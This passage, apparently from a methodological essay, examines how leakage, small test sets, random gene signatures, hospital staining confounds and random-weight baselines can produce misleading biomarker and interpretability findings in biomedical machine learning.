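10 × 1.1 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 3.4 standard deviations

and a cut-off halfway between them classifies about 95% of the patients correctly. Cross-validating the ten-feature rule gives nearly the same figure. It looks like a fair test, because the researcher sets each patient aside while fitting the rule. But every patient had already helped to choose the ten features. If the researcher chooses ten features afresh in each round, using only that round's training patients, the accuracy drops to about 50%.

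Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed the effect in real measurements. They used data on the activity of 2,000 genes in 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissues, and shuffled the labels so that any link between genes and labels was accidental. An algorithm then discarded the least useful genes step by step. When they selected the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the final fitting, the classification rule made almost no errors with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, the error rate was 40% to 45%, which is roughly what guessing gives for groups this unequal in size.

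With the true labels, the same mistake exaggerated a real signal. A three-gene rule appeared to misclassify 6.5% of the colon samples, but the corrected estimates were about 15%. On a leukaemia data set, the apparent error rate was zero and the corrected rate was about 5%. A very low error rate from a leaky test therefore doesn't show whether there is any real signal.

Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan use the word for any spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their eight types of leakage include choosing features on all the data and using an input that gives away the answer, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it. They found 22 reviews in 17 fields that had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running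 list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One entry is a review of 41 genomics papers, in 23 of which researchers had selected features on the training and test data together.

Because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews by researchers who were looking for errors, these counts do not give the share of all papers with leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem.

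Careful teams also make a milder form of this mistake. If they try ten learning algorithms, cross-validate each one properly and report the best result, the reported figure is too good, because part of the best algorithm's lead over the others is luck. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* measured this effect on gene-activity data with ten standard methods and called it "drastic".

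Sparse autoencoders make leakage easy because they supply thousands of features to choose from. If a team scans 16,384 features for the ones that best separate two groups of patients, then cross-validates a probe on those features with the same patients, it repeats the mistake in the worked example with more features. Holland and colleagues guarded against this by retesting their associations on other patients.

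### The luck of a single split

A split with no leakage can still mislead when the test set is small. The first test set for the 70-gene breast cancer signature that became MammaPrint had 19 patients. A rule that is right for 70% of patients will classify at least 17 out of 19 correctly about one time in twenty.

The remedy is to split the data many times instead of once. As *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer* explains, the published split is one of an enormous number of equally legitimate splits, so one can repeat the whole analysis on many others and see where the published success rate falls among the results. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, did this for seven published studies and found that all seven had reported overly optimistic results. According to a summary by Bischoff (2005), in *Funktionelle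 Genomik und Tumorprognose*, the classification was very unreliable in five of them.

MammaPrint's 70-gene signature later predicted outcomes in a group of 295 patients, so it was not noise. That result did not show whether those genes had any special role in the disease.

### Seventy genes and seventy others

By 2004 three research groups had published lists of genes that predicted the course of breast cancer, and the lists had very little in common. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17. Differences in the chips, patients and statistics the groups used could have explained the small overlap. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2004) eliminated these differences by using one data set and one method, the ones that had produced the 70-gene signature.

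The data covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. The original team had ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with survival free of metastasis and kept the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues built more classifiers from genes lower down the ranking, 70 at a time. Seven of these predicted as well as the original, including one made of the genes ranked 701 to 770. They then repeated this with 1,000 different choices of training patients. In more than 70% of these repeats, at least one set of lower-ranked genes did as well as the top 70.

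The top 70 genes also changed with the choice of patients. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew new training groups of 77 from the same 96 patients, any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared only about 34 genes on average. When they used a resampling method that simulates drawing new patients, the overlap fell to about 12 genes.

Three properties of the data explain this. Many genes correlate with survival (1,234 at a false discovery rate of 10%), the correlations are all similar in strength, and they vary from one group of patients to the next. The significant genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.1 in a group of 77 patients, so a gene ranked around 1,000th had a real chance of reaching the top 70 in another group.

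More patients would reduce the error, but the early breast cancer studies had about a hundred. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* that such studies would need several thousand patients before two lists typically shared half their genes.

### Why random genes predict survival

If so many sets of genes predict survival, perhaps a set chosen at random would too. This matters because hundreds of cancer papers have assumed that it would not. In these papers, researchers study a mechanism in cells or animals, find the genes whose activity changes when the mechanism is active, and show that the activity of those genes predicts how long patients live. They conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

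In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tried the third step on signatures unrelated to cancer. One described how blood cells change when people laugh after a meal. Another came from the brains of mice that had lost fights with other mice, and a third from skin cells at different places on the body. All three predicted survival in the 295 patients at the conventional level of significance.

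They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Larger random sets were much more likely to predict survival. More than 90% of those with over 100 genes did, as did all 1,000 sets matched in size to each of the two largest signatures, which had 714 and 1,345 genes.

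The cause is cell proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide. Doctors have long known that fast-dividing breast tumours tend to have worse outcomes. Thousands of genes change their activity when cells divide, so proliferation affects measurements across the genome. Venet and colleagues took PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, and found the 131 genes whose activity followed it most closely across 36 normal tissues. They used the median activity of those genes as an index of proliferation. In the breast tumours, 58% of the genes on the chip correlated with the index.

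A random set of 100 genes will therefore contain dozens that carry some trace of proliferation. As in the noise example, combining them largely cancels the fluctuations of individual genes and leaves the signal they share, but here that signal is real. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for the proliferation index, both published and random signatures lost most of their predictive power, although a few published ones remained strong. Adjusting for a shuffled version of the index made no difference, so the adjustment had not simply damaged the data.

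Some earlier teams tried to exclude proliferation by deleting the known cell-division genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues showed that this doesn't work, because the signal extends far beyond those genes. They compare the situation to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household. Television ownership and lifespan both tend to increase with national wealth, as do many other things.

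A held-out test cannot detect this problem, however independent the test is. Proliferation is real biology and affects survival at every hospital, so a signature of laughter could pass even when independent researchers test it as a locked model at a new site. Passing would still not be evidence of a link between laughter and cancer.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends one such signature, disputes this. It objects that the three odd signatures predicted only weakly, with hazard ratios (which compare the death rates of the high-risk and low-risk groups) between 1.8 and 2.4. It also argues that a random signature that predicts well in one group of patients will fail in others, whereas one with a biological basis will continue to predict well.

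The point about strength is fair, and it is a reason to compare a signature with random sets instead of with zero. The point about replication is weaker for breast cancer as a whole. Venet and colleagues repeated their analysis in a second group of about 380 to 390 patients, using 1,890 gene sets from across biomedicine. Around half of these sets also predicted outcomes in that group, and only about 30% of the 47 published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

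The objection may hold in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* generated over 5 million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcomes in each of three patient groups, but none also did so in a fourth. Random signatures seem to replicate rarely in pancreatic cancer, but they usually do in breast cancer. Researchers can tell which case applies only by comparing their signature with random ones.

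### Controls that nobody could see

The largest test of the field's methods included controls from the start. The US Food and Drug Administration led this project, MAQC-II, to find out how reliably researchers could make predictions from gene activity. The MAQC Consortium (2010), in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices*, gave six data sets to 36 teams and asked them to predict 13 endpoints, including liver damage in rodents and, where the data were available, survival in three human cancers. The teams built more than 30,000 models. Each endpoint had an independently collected validation set, according to *The top-scoring ‘N’ algorithm*. For multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the training set had 340 patients and the validation set had 214.

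Some of the endpoints were controls, and the teams did not know which. The positive control was the patient's sex. Men and women differ in the activity of genes on the sex chromosomes, so a competent analysis should predict sex almost perfectly. The negative control was a set of randomly assigned labels, which no valid analysis can predict better than chance. The models predicted sex very well and the random labels no better than chance. For the remaining endpoints, performance depended mostly on the endpoint and the team's skill, and quite different methods did about equally well.

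Both controls make the other results easier to interpret. If a team can predict sex but not survival, its methods evidently work, so the genes probably carry little information about survival. If a team appears to predict random labels, its procedure leaks information about the test labels. People who search a model for concepts could use the same controls by hiding a property they know the model encodes among the targets and adding a set of shuffled labels.

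Shuffling patients' outcomes would not have exposed the laughter signature. Shuffling destroys the link between survival and every gene, including the link through proliferation, so the signature would correctly fail on shuffled outcomes and still pass on real ones. Shuffling outcomes tests whether a procedure finds signals that don't exist. To test whether a signal is specific to the genes in a signature, researchers have to keep the real outcomes and swap in random genes.

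### When an unstable signature is good enough

Defenders of gene signatures can fairly answer much of this by saying that a test doesn't need a unique list of genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast tumours from eight data sets and derived signatures from separate groups of patients. Even with 600 patients per group, two signatures shared only 16.56% of their genes on average. Yet with 300 patients, their predictions agreed for 94.61% of tumours.

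This is unsurprising if many genes carry the same proliferation signal, because many different lists can then measure it. A hospital can pick one list, keep it unchanged and check that its predictions hold up. Venet and colleagues accept this, and state that their results have no bearing on whether the signatures are clinically useful.

The reply doesn't justify a claim to have learned something from the list, because that claim is about the particular genes, and the test would have gone about as well with others. Ein-Dor and colleagues warn that a gene's place in a prognostic list does not necessarily show its importance in the disease. In their ranking, EZH2, a gene that makes cancers more aggressive, came 92nd and the cancer gene NRAS came 260th, so anyone who looked for drug targets only among the top 70 would have missed both.

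A stable list would not be enough evidence either. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* compared ways of choosing genes and found two that chose much the same genes each time, but those genes predicted worse than genes picked at random. Both methods favoured genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of which patients were ill, so the lists were stable because of a quirk of the measurements.

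An extracted concept is a claim about particular features, so it needs the comparison with random alternatives that Venet and colleagues made. Suppose a team finds that an SAE feature for "disordered collagen" predicts relapse in new patients at a new hospital. The team can draw 1,000 other features at random from the same dictionary, matched for how often they are active, and test each on the same patients. If 300 of them predict relapse equally well, the feature may still be useful for sorting patients, but its success is no evidence that collagen is related to relapse.

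## How do confounds get into a deep model's concepts?

Comparing a feature with random ones gives little protection against a confounder that the feature captures well. In the two-hospital example, a feature for purple slides would predict relapse better than any feature that tracks the hospital less closely, so it could outperform 1,000 random features even though it reflects which hospital a slide came from.

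### From a dye to a concept

Every laboratory fixes, slices, stains and scans tissue in its own way. Many research groups now analyse the resulting images with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad unlabelled data and then reused for many tasks. Such a model learns whatever recurs in its training images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this way of learning rewards the model for encoding technical artifacts alongside biology, since both recur.

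The artifact becomes a problem when researchers train a classifier on the model's activations to predict an outcome that is more common at one hospital than another, because using the dye then makes the classifier more accurate. If the researchers examine the classifier with an SAE or an attribution method, the tool will correctly show a feature that the model encodes and uses.

Pathologists may not recognise that a feature reflects a staining artifact. Hematoxylin, the purple half of the standard stain, colours cell nuclei, and dark nuclei are also a sign of cancer. A pathologist who looks at the images that activate the feature most strongly could reasonably label it "dark, crowded nuclei", which sounds like a finding about tumours.

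The causes in the example run in two directions from the hospital:

purple slides ← hospital → more relapses

The dye in the slides has no direct causal link to relapse, and adding more patients from these hospitals only repeats the same confound. With 200 test patients, half of whom relapse, the purple rule's AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.76. With 20,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 0.69 to 0.71. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of how well the dye predicts relapse at these two hospitals, but no information about tumours.

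Hospitals can also differ in how they assign labels. Pathologists often disagree about the grade of a prostate tumour, so a model may learn one hospital's grading habits along with its dye. In *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) had one lead pathologist regrade a sample of slides from every site, which let them separate differences between graders from differences between laboratories and scanners.

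### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

The classic measurements predate today's foundation models. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas. They used data from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for a type of kidney cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so most of the signal came from the images rather than from the mix of patients.

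Standardising the colours helped only a little. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 with every method Howard and colleagues tried, probably in part because hospitals also differ in image texture, which colour correction leaves largely unchanged. In a simulation with 69 slides from a single hospital, they added an artificial staining artifact to 23 slides chosen at random. A network identified the 23 perfectly, and its AUROC was still at least 0.934 after colour correction.

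To find out how much these signatures inflate other results, they trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours under two kinds of cross-validation. Standard cross-validation let slides from one hospital fall into both the training and test groups, while preserved-site cross-validation kept all of a hospital's slides in one group. Preserved-site cross-validation lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics the networks could predict under standard cross-validation, they could no longer predict 20.

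| Characteristic | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| *PIK3R1* mutation, squamous lung cancer | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

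An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that a pattern learned at some hospitals was reversed at others, though some of the mutations were so rare that chance may have contributed. Predictions of characteristics that pathologists can see, such as grade and tumour subtype, mostly remained accurate. So did predictions of mutations in *TP53*, a common cancer gene, in several cancers. Performance fell most for predictions with no obvious visible basis in the slide, which are the ones most likely to attract someone looking for superhuman knowledge.

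### Foundation models still encode the hospital

Newer models learn from many more slides, but their representations still reflect which hospital a slide came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five hospitals. For each patch, they took the 50 others that the model represented most similarly and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its hospital. Patches with the same cancer type outnumbered those from the same hospital in only one model, Virchow2, by a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

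The activations of another model, Phikon-v2, predicted the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. When a patch's nearest neighbours in this model's activations pointed to the wrong cancer type, the closest of them came from the same hospital as the patch in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a larger benchmark, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The results were similar. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that probes could recover the origin of most patches from every model.

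Grisi and colleagues examined 20 pathology models in 2026. On slides of lymph nodes, a simple classifier could read the hospital from the activations with 91% to 100% accuracy, and could tell tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy. Since every model encoded both, they measured which had more influence. For each patch they computed

margin = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

where *d*₁ is the average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same hospital, and *d*₂ is the average distance to the five nearest with the same biology from other hospitals. A positive margin means that shared biology brings patches closer together than a shared hospital does. The median margin was negative for 7 of the 20 models. Even in Virchow2, the best model by this measure, the hospital mattered at least as much as biology for 12.9% of patches. In the worst model it did so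 for 99.3%.

Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a model trained on everyday photographs. It identified the hospital with 91% accuracy, so a network can detect which hospital a slide came from without being trained on slides. Its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, which suggests that training on tissue can strengthen the hospital's influence.

A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without using that information, so *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers use it. The study took slides from two hospitals at a time and built training sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis rose in steps from none to complete. It measured the link by Cramér's V, which for two hospitals and two diagnoses is the size of the correlation between them. (V is 0.4 in the purple stain example.)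 The test slides always had a V of 0, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy. A test set with the same link as the training set would have hidden that loss. Across six foundation models and four data sets, accuracy generally fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, though two models held up well on breast cancer slides.

In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported that extra training raised every tested model's score on the benchmark from Kömen and colleagues by 0.048 to 0.366, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ended up scoring near 0.9 and lost little of their ability to recognise tissue. This training targets differences in stains and scanners, but confounders can also come from the patient's body.

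### Shortcuts made of real biology

Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick used more than 8,000 samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers to study models that predict molecular markers from slides. The university's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) gives mutations in the gene *BRAF* as an example of shortcut learning. These often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up. A model can predict *BRAF* mutations by recognising MSI, but it will fail on patients who have only one of the two.

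To test for this, the Warwick researchers measured accuracy within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast tumours or MSI, and found that it fell substantially. For some markers, the models scored just over 80%, while using only the tumour grade that pathologists already assign gave about 75%.

Howard and colleagues' models could still predict *BRAF* mutations in colorectal cancer when the training and test data came from different hospitals, and earlier models had done so in outside data, so the signal comes from biology and not from one hospital's dye. But *BRAF* mutations and MSI are associated at every hospital, so a model that recognises only MSI would pass the same tests.

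A group at Brown University investigated a claim closer to superhuman knowledge. Published papers had reported that models could identify cancer mutations from ordinary slides, which no pathologist can do by eye, so the group needed another way to check a model's answers. *Explainable AI busts open black boxes*, from the Carney Institute for Brain Science, describes how they used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours, then analysed each cluster's molecules to find out whether it had a mutation in the gene *KRAS*. They trained a model on clusters of known status and used it to classify the many clusters on a slide.

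The model's predictions were often wrong. If the mutation left visible signs in the cells themselves, this training should have given the model a good chance of finding them. With ordinary whole slides instead, the model was usually right about the mutation, apparently because it relied on features related to inflammation, which is only weakly associated with the mutation. In one case it correctly classified a slide as free of the mutation while marking some of the slide's cells as mutated. This would have passed a test that checked only the whole-slide prediction.

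The experiment removes the support for the claim that these models had learned to detect visible signs of *KRAS* mutations. It does not rule out such signs in other tissues or at a larger scale than a cluster of cells.

### Separating an enzyme from the genome

In one case, researchers found a confounder in models of DNA and removed it. In a cell, proteins can reach some stretches of DNA, while the rest is tightly packed. Biologists map the open stretches with ATAC-seq, in which an enzyme called Tn5 cuts the DNA wherever it can reach, and they count the cuts at each position. But Tn5 also cuts some short sequences more readily than others, so the counts depend on the enzyme's sequence bias as well as on how open the DNA is.

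A network trained to predict these counts from the DNA sequence will learn both. Attribution then shows Tn5's preferred sequences among the patterns that most influence the network's predictions, alongside the binding sites of proteins that control genes. Held-out validation doesn't detect the problem, because Tn5 has the same sequence preferences on chromosomes left out of training and in every laboratory that uses it.

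ChromBPNet, a model from Anshul Kundaje's laboratory at Stanford University, deals with this by splitting the prediction between two networks:

1. The researchers train a small network on closed regions only. Few proteins bind there, so the pattern of the remaining cuts mostly reflects Tn5's preferences.
2. They freeze this network and train a larger one beside it on data that include the open regions. At each position they add the score *b* from the frozen network to the score *r* from the new one, and the predicted share of cuts is proportional to e^(*b* + *r*). Since *b* already accounts for the enzyme, the new network gains little by learning Tn5's preferences again.
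3. They discard the frozen network and interpret the other one.

Researchers can check the result by inserting sequences into random DNA. The sequence Tn5 cuts most readily should now have almost no effect on the prediction, but a real protein's binding site should still produce a footprint, a dip in the cuts where the protein would shield the DNA.

The method requires regions where the confounder acts almost alone. It can also remove too much. If the small network learns a protein's binding site from the closed regions, the correction will subtract that too, so users have to inspect what the small network has learned before relying on it.

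### Checks for a suspected confounder

The easiest check is to predict the outcome from the suspected confounders alone. In the purple stain example, the hospital's name gives an AUROC of 0.70, the same as the tint, so the tint adds nothing. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* compared a model that predicts MSI from slides with one that used recorded clinical variables. The slide model did better, and adding the clinical variables barely improved it. This is encouraging, but such a baseline can include only recorded variables, and patients' files often omit details such as the batch of dye or the scanner's settings.

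Preserved-site cross-validation tests the model on hospitals it has not seen, so it accounts for unrecorded differences between hospitals. In the same colorectal study, the signal shrank under this test but remained substantial. The method cannot detect a confounder that is present everywhere, such as MSI in the prediction of *BRAF*, or Tn5. It also needs enough hospitals with both kinds of patient. In the colorectal data used by Howard and colleagues, one organisation supplied most of the patients with a known MSI status, so one of the three groups contained over three-quarters of them.

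Researchers can also compare patients who relapsed with patients who did not, matched by hospital, age, grade and scanner. Within either hospital in the example, all the slides have the same tint, so the purple rule's AUROC drops to 0.5. Matching can't account for variables nobody recorded, and it can hide real effects. If a mutation makes tumours more aggressive, it will change their grade, and comparing only tumours of equal grade removes part of the mutation's effect on the tissue. This objection applies to the subgroup results from Warwick, but they still count against any claim that a model detects something in the tissue beyond the grade.

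A negative-control outcome is something that the concept could not plausibly affect but the confounder could. If a feature labelled "dark, crowded nuclei" predicts which scanner produced the image as well as it predicts relapse, the label is probably wrong. De Jong and colleagues used the hospital as this kind of control task. Shuffled labels cannot replace it, because they have no link to the scanner either. Choosing the control takes some knowledge of the field. For example, Howard and colleagues cite real differences in tumour grade and receptor status between ancestry groups, so ancestry is a poor control for breast cancer slides. If the feature does not predict the control, that rules out only those confounders that would have affected the control.

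The most direct check is to measure the same samples again by other means. A laboratory can restain or rescan the tissue and see whether the feature's activation changes. For open DNA, biologists can use DNase I, an enzyme with different sequence preferences from Tn5, and trust the patterns that appear with both. But measuring again cannot undo changes that occurred before the sample reached the instrument. If blood from patients waited longer for processing than blood from controls, the damage to its DNA fragments will show up on any sequencing machine.

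### When the hospital and the outcome coincide

Statistical adjustment promises a way to keep the existing data and subtract the confounder's effect. It works by comparing patients who differ in outcome but not in hospital. Suppose that a measurement depends on both:

measurement = *a* + *b* × relapse + *c* × hospital + noise

Here relapse is 1 for patients who relapse and 0 for the others, and hospital is 1 for the referral centre and 0 for the other hospital. The number *b* is the biological effect and *c* is the effect of the laboratory. If every patient at the referral centre relapses and nobody at the other hospital does, the two variables are equal for every patient, and the equation becomes

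measurement = *a* + (*b* + *c*) × relapse + noise

The data now determine only the sum of *b* and *c*. If the two groups differ by 5 units, the difference may be entirely biological (*b* = 5, *c* = 0), entirely technical (*b* = 0, *c* = 5), or a biological effect of 12 partly offset by a laboratory effect of −7. All three explanations fit the data equally well, and adding patients from the same hospitals would not distinguish them. An adjustment that removes every difference between hospitals also removes any biological difference. If the analyst sets the method to preserve differences between outcomes, it will also preserve the differences in dye. The ovarian cancer researchers created this problem when they ran all their control samples before all their cancer samples.

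A near-perfect correlation between hospital and outcome is almost as bad as a perfect one. If *r* is the correlation, the number of patients needed to estimate *b* with a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²). With relapse rates of 70% and 30% at the two hospitals, *r* is 0.4 and a study needs about 1.2 times as many patients as with no correlation. At 95% and 5% it needs about 5 times as many, and at 99% and 1% about 25 times.

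Carretero and colleagues tried a standard correction called ComBat, which shifts and rescales each hospital's data to remove differences between hospitals while trying to preserve biological ones. They scored each combination of model, classifier and data set by its accuracy across all strengths of the link between hospital and diagnosis. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations. It often helped on one data set of lymph node slides and nearly always hurt on breast cancer slides. The dependable remedy is to collect samples from patients with each diagnosis at every site and process them in mixed batches before measuring them.

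### Finding confounders by opening the model

Defenders of interpretability can reply that confounders are a reason to look inside models. A failed test at a new hospital doesn't identify what went wrong, and a team may have no data from a new hospital. The Carney Institute makes this case with LENS, a tool from the Brown group that shows which visual features a network uses to recognise an object. For bees, these include flower petals, because many of the training photographs showed bees on flowers. *HERO* (2026) likewise argues that when a model predicts things a pathologist can't, people need to see which regions of tissue drove the result and judge whether those regions make biological sense.

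In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict from slides whether breast tumours have receptors for oestrogen and progesterone. They sorted image patches into 25 clusters by appearance and asked five pathologists to describe the clusters without seeing the models' predictions. Most of the associations they found between appearance and predicted receptor status were already known, such as the one between low-grade tumours and having the receptors. But the models tended to classify mucinous tumours, which produce a lot of mucus, as lacking the receptors. Such tumours usually have them, so a pathologist can tell that the models have learned something wrong.

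I think the reply is right about familiar errors, because people know that petals are not part of a bee, that Tn5 has favourite sequences and that mucinous tumours usually have the receptors. Nobody has such knowledge about a concept that is new to science, so an unfamiliar artifact and mechanism can look equally strange or, like the dark nuclei, equally plausible. Robustness measures have a similar limit, since the margin that Grisi and colleagues use works only for confounders that somebody has already named and labelled. Examining the model's internals can still help researchers decide which differences to look for. If a feature seems to depend on dark nuclei, they can restain a few slides and see whether the feature still responds.

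## How do we know the concept is in the model and not made by the tool?

Probes, SAEs and attribution methods are algorithms that fit patterns to data, and they can return sensible-looking concepts from a network that has learned nothing. Restaining a slide shows whether a feature follows the tissue or the dye, but not whether the feature is in the model.

Brain imaging had a similar problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan in the usual way. Several spots in its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers thousands of spots, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

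*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, collects similar results from AI. Attribution, probes and SAEs have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So have causal methods, which alter a network's internals and measure the effect on its output. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a completely random language model did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

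The paper distinguishes four faults that can lie behind such results. Suppose a team reports that a tissue model has a feature for disordered collagen:

- Estimation error: the feature would vanish with another random seed, another sample of slides or a proper correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: the model represents collagen in a form that no single feature can capture, so even the best feature describes it poorly.
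- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well, and the team has reported one of them.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: the team measured whether a probe could read collagen from the activations, then claimed that the model uses collagen.

Ordinary statistical methods deal with estimation error, and a comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches. Neither removes non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

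### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

The comparison works like a drug trial with a placebo. Researchers run their whole analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then give the same architecture new random weights *B* times and repeat the analysis on each copy. If *r* of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

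p = (1 + *r*) / (*B* + 1)

This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if training had added nothing. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

A probe can do well even on a copy of the model with random weights, because the copy still receives the input. A review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and the probe can learn the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with 100 random copies. With 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the copies. The later layers did score higher than the copies, so BERT may well have learned something about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy was poor evidence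 of it.

A test on place names shows how to separate what a network's layers have learned from what was already in their input. Probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was well beyond chance. Only this difference is evidence that the layers had learned geography, and it is much smaller than the probe's total score.

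The same caution applies to scientific models. A probe could recover the proportion of G and C letters in a DNA sequence from a network with random weights, because that proportion is a property of the input.

### How a feature gets its name

An SAE is trained to minimise, on average over many inputs,

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations *x*, each *f* is the strength of one feature, and λ sets the balance between an accurate reconstruction and few active features. Some designs drop the second term and simply keep the strongest few features. Either way, the SAE gets no reward for finding features that mean something or that the model uses in later layers.

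Features are given a meaning after extraction, usually by a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second language model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The second model's accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

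A description based on the passages that activate a feature can't show which passages the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these misses by having a language model write new passages similar to each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, so poorly written passages don't explain most of the misses. Most features did well, but average sensitivity (the share of new passages that activate a feature) fell as dictionaries grew. A feature called "disordered collagen" might likewise respond to only some of the tissue that fits its name, and we would then learn little about disordered collagen in general by studying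 the feature.

A high interpretability score doesn't show that the network has learned anything either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of features got similar scores. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. The random networks evidently preserved enough of the text's structure for an SAE to find interpretable features.

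Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference, since a feature for the word *lion* is as easy to verify as one for a subtle idea. The type of input also matters. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts are less visible on the surface of the input than concepts in text. The results from scrambling the protein model ESM-2 fit this pattern, since the remaining features tracked single amino acids and the ones for binding sites disappeared.

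### SAEs with random parts

One control uses a random network to test whether training the model mattered. Another keeps the trained model but makes the sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly random, to test whether training the SAE mattered.

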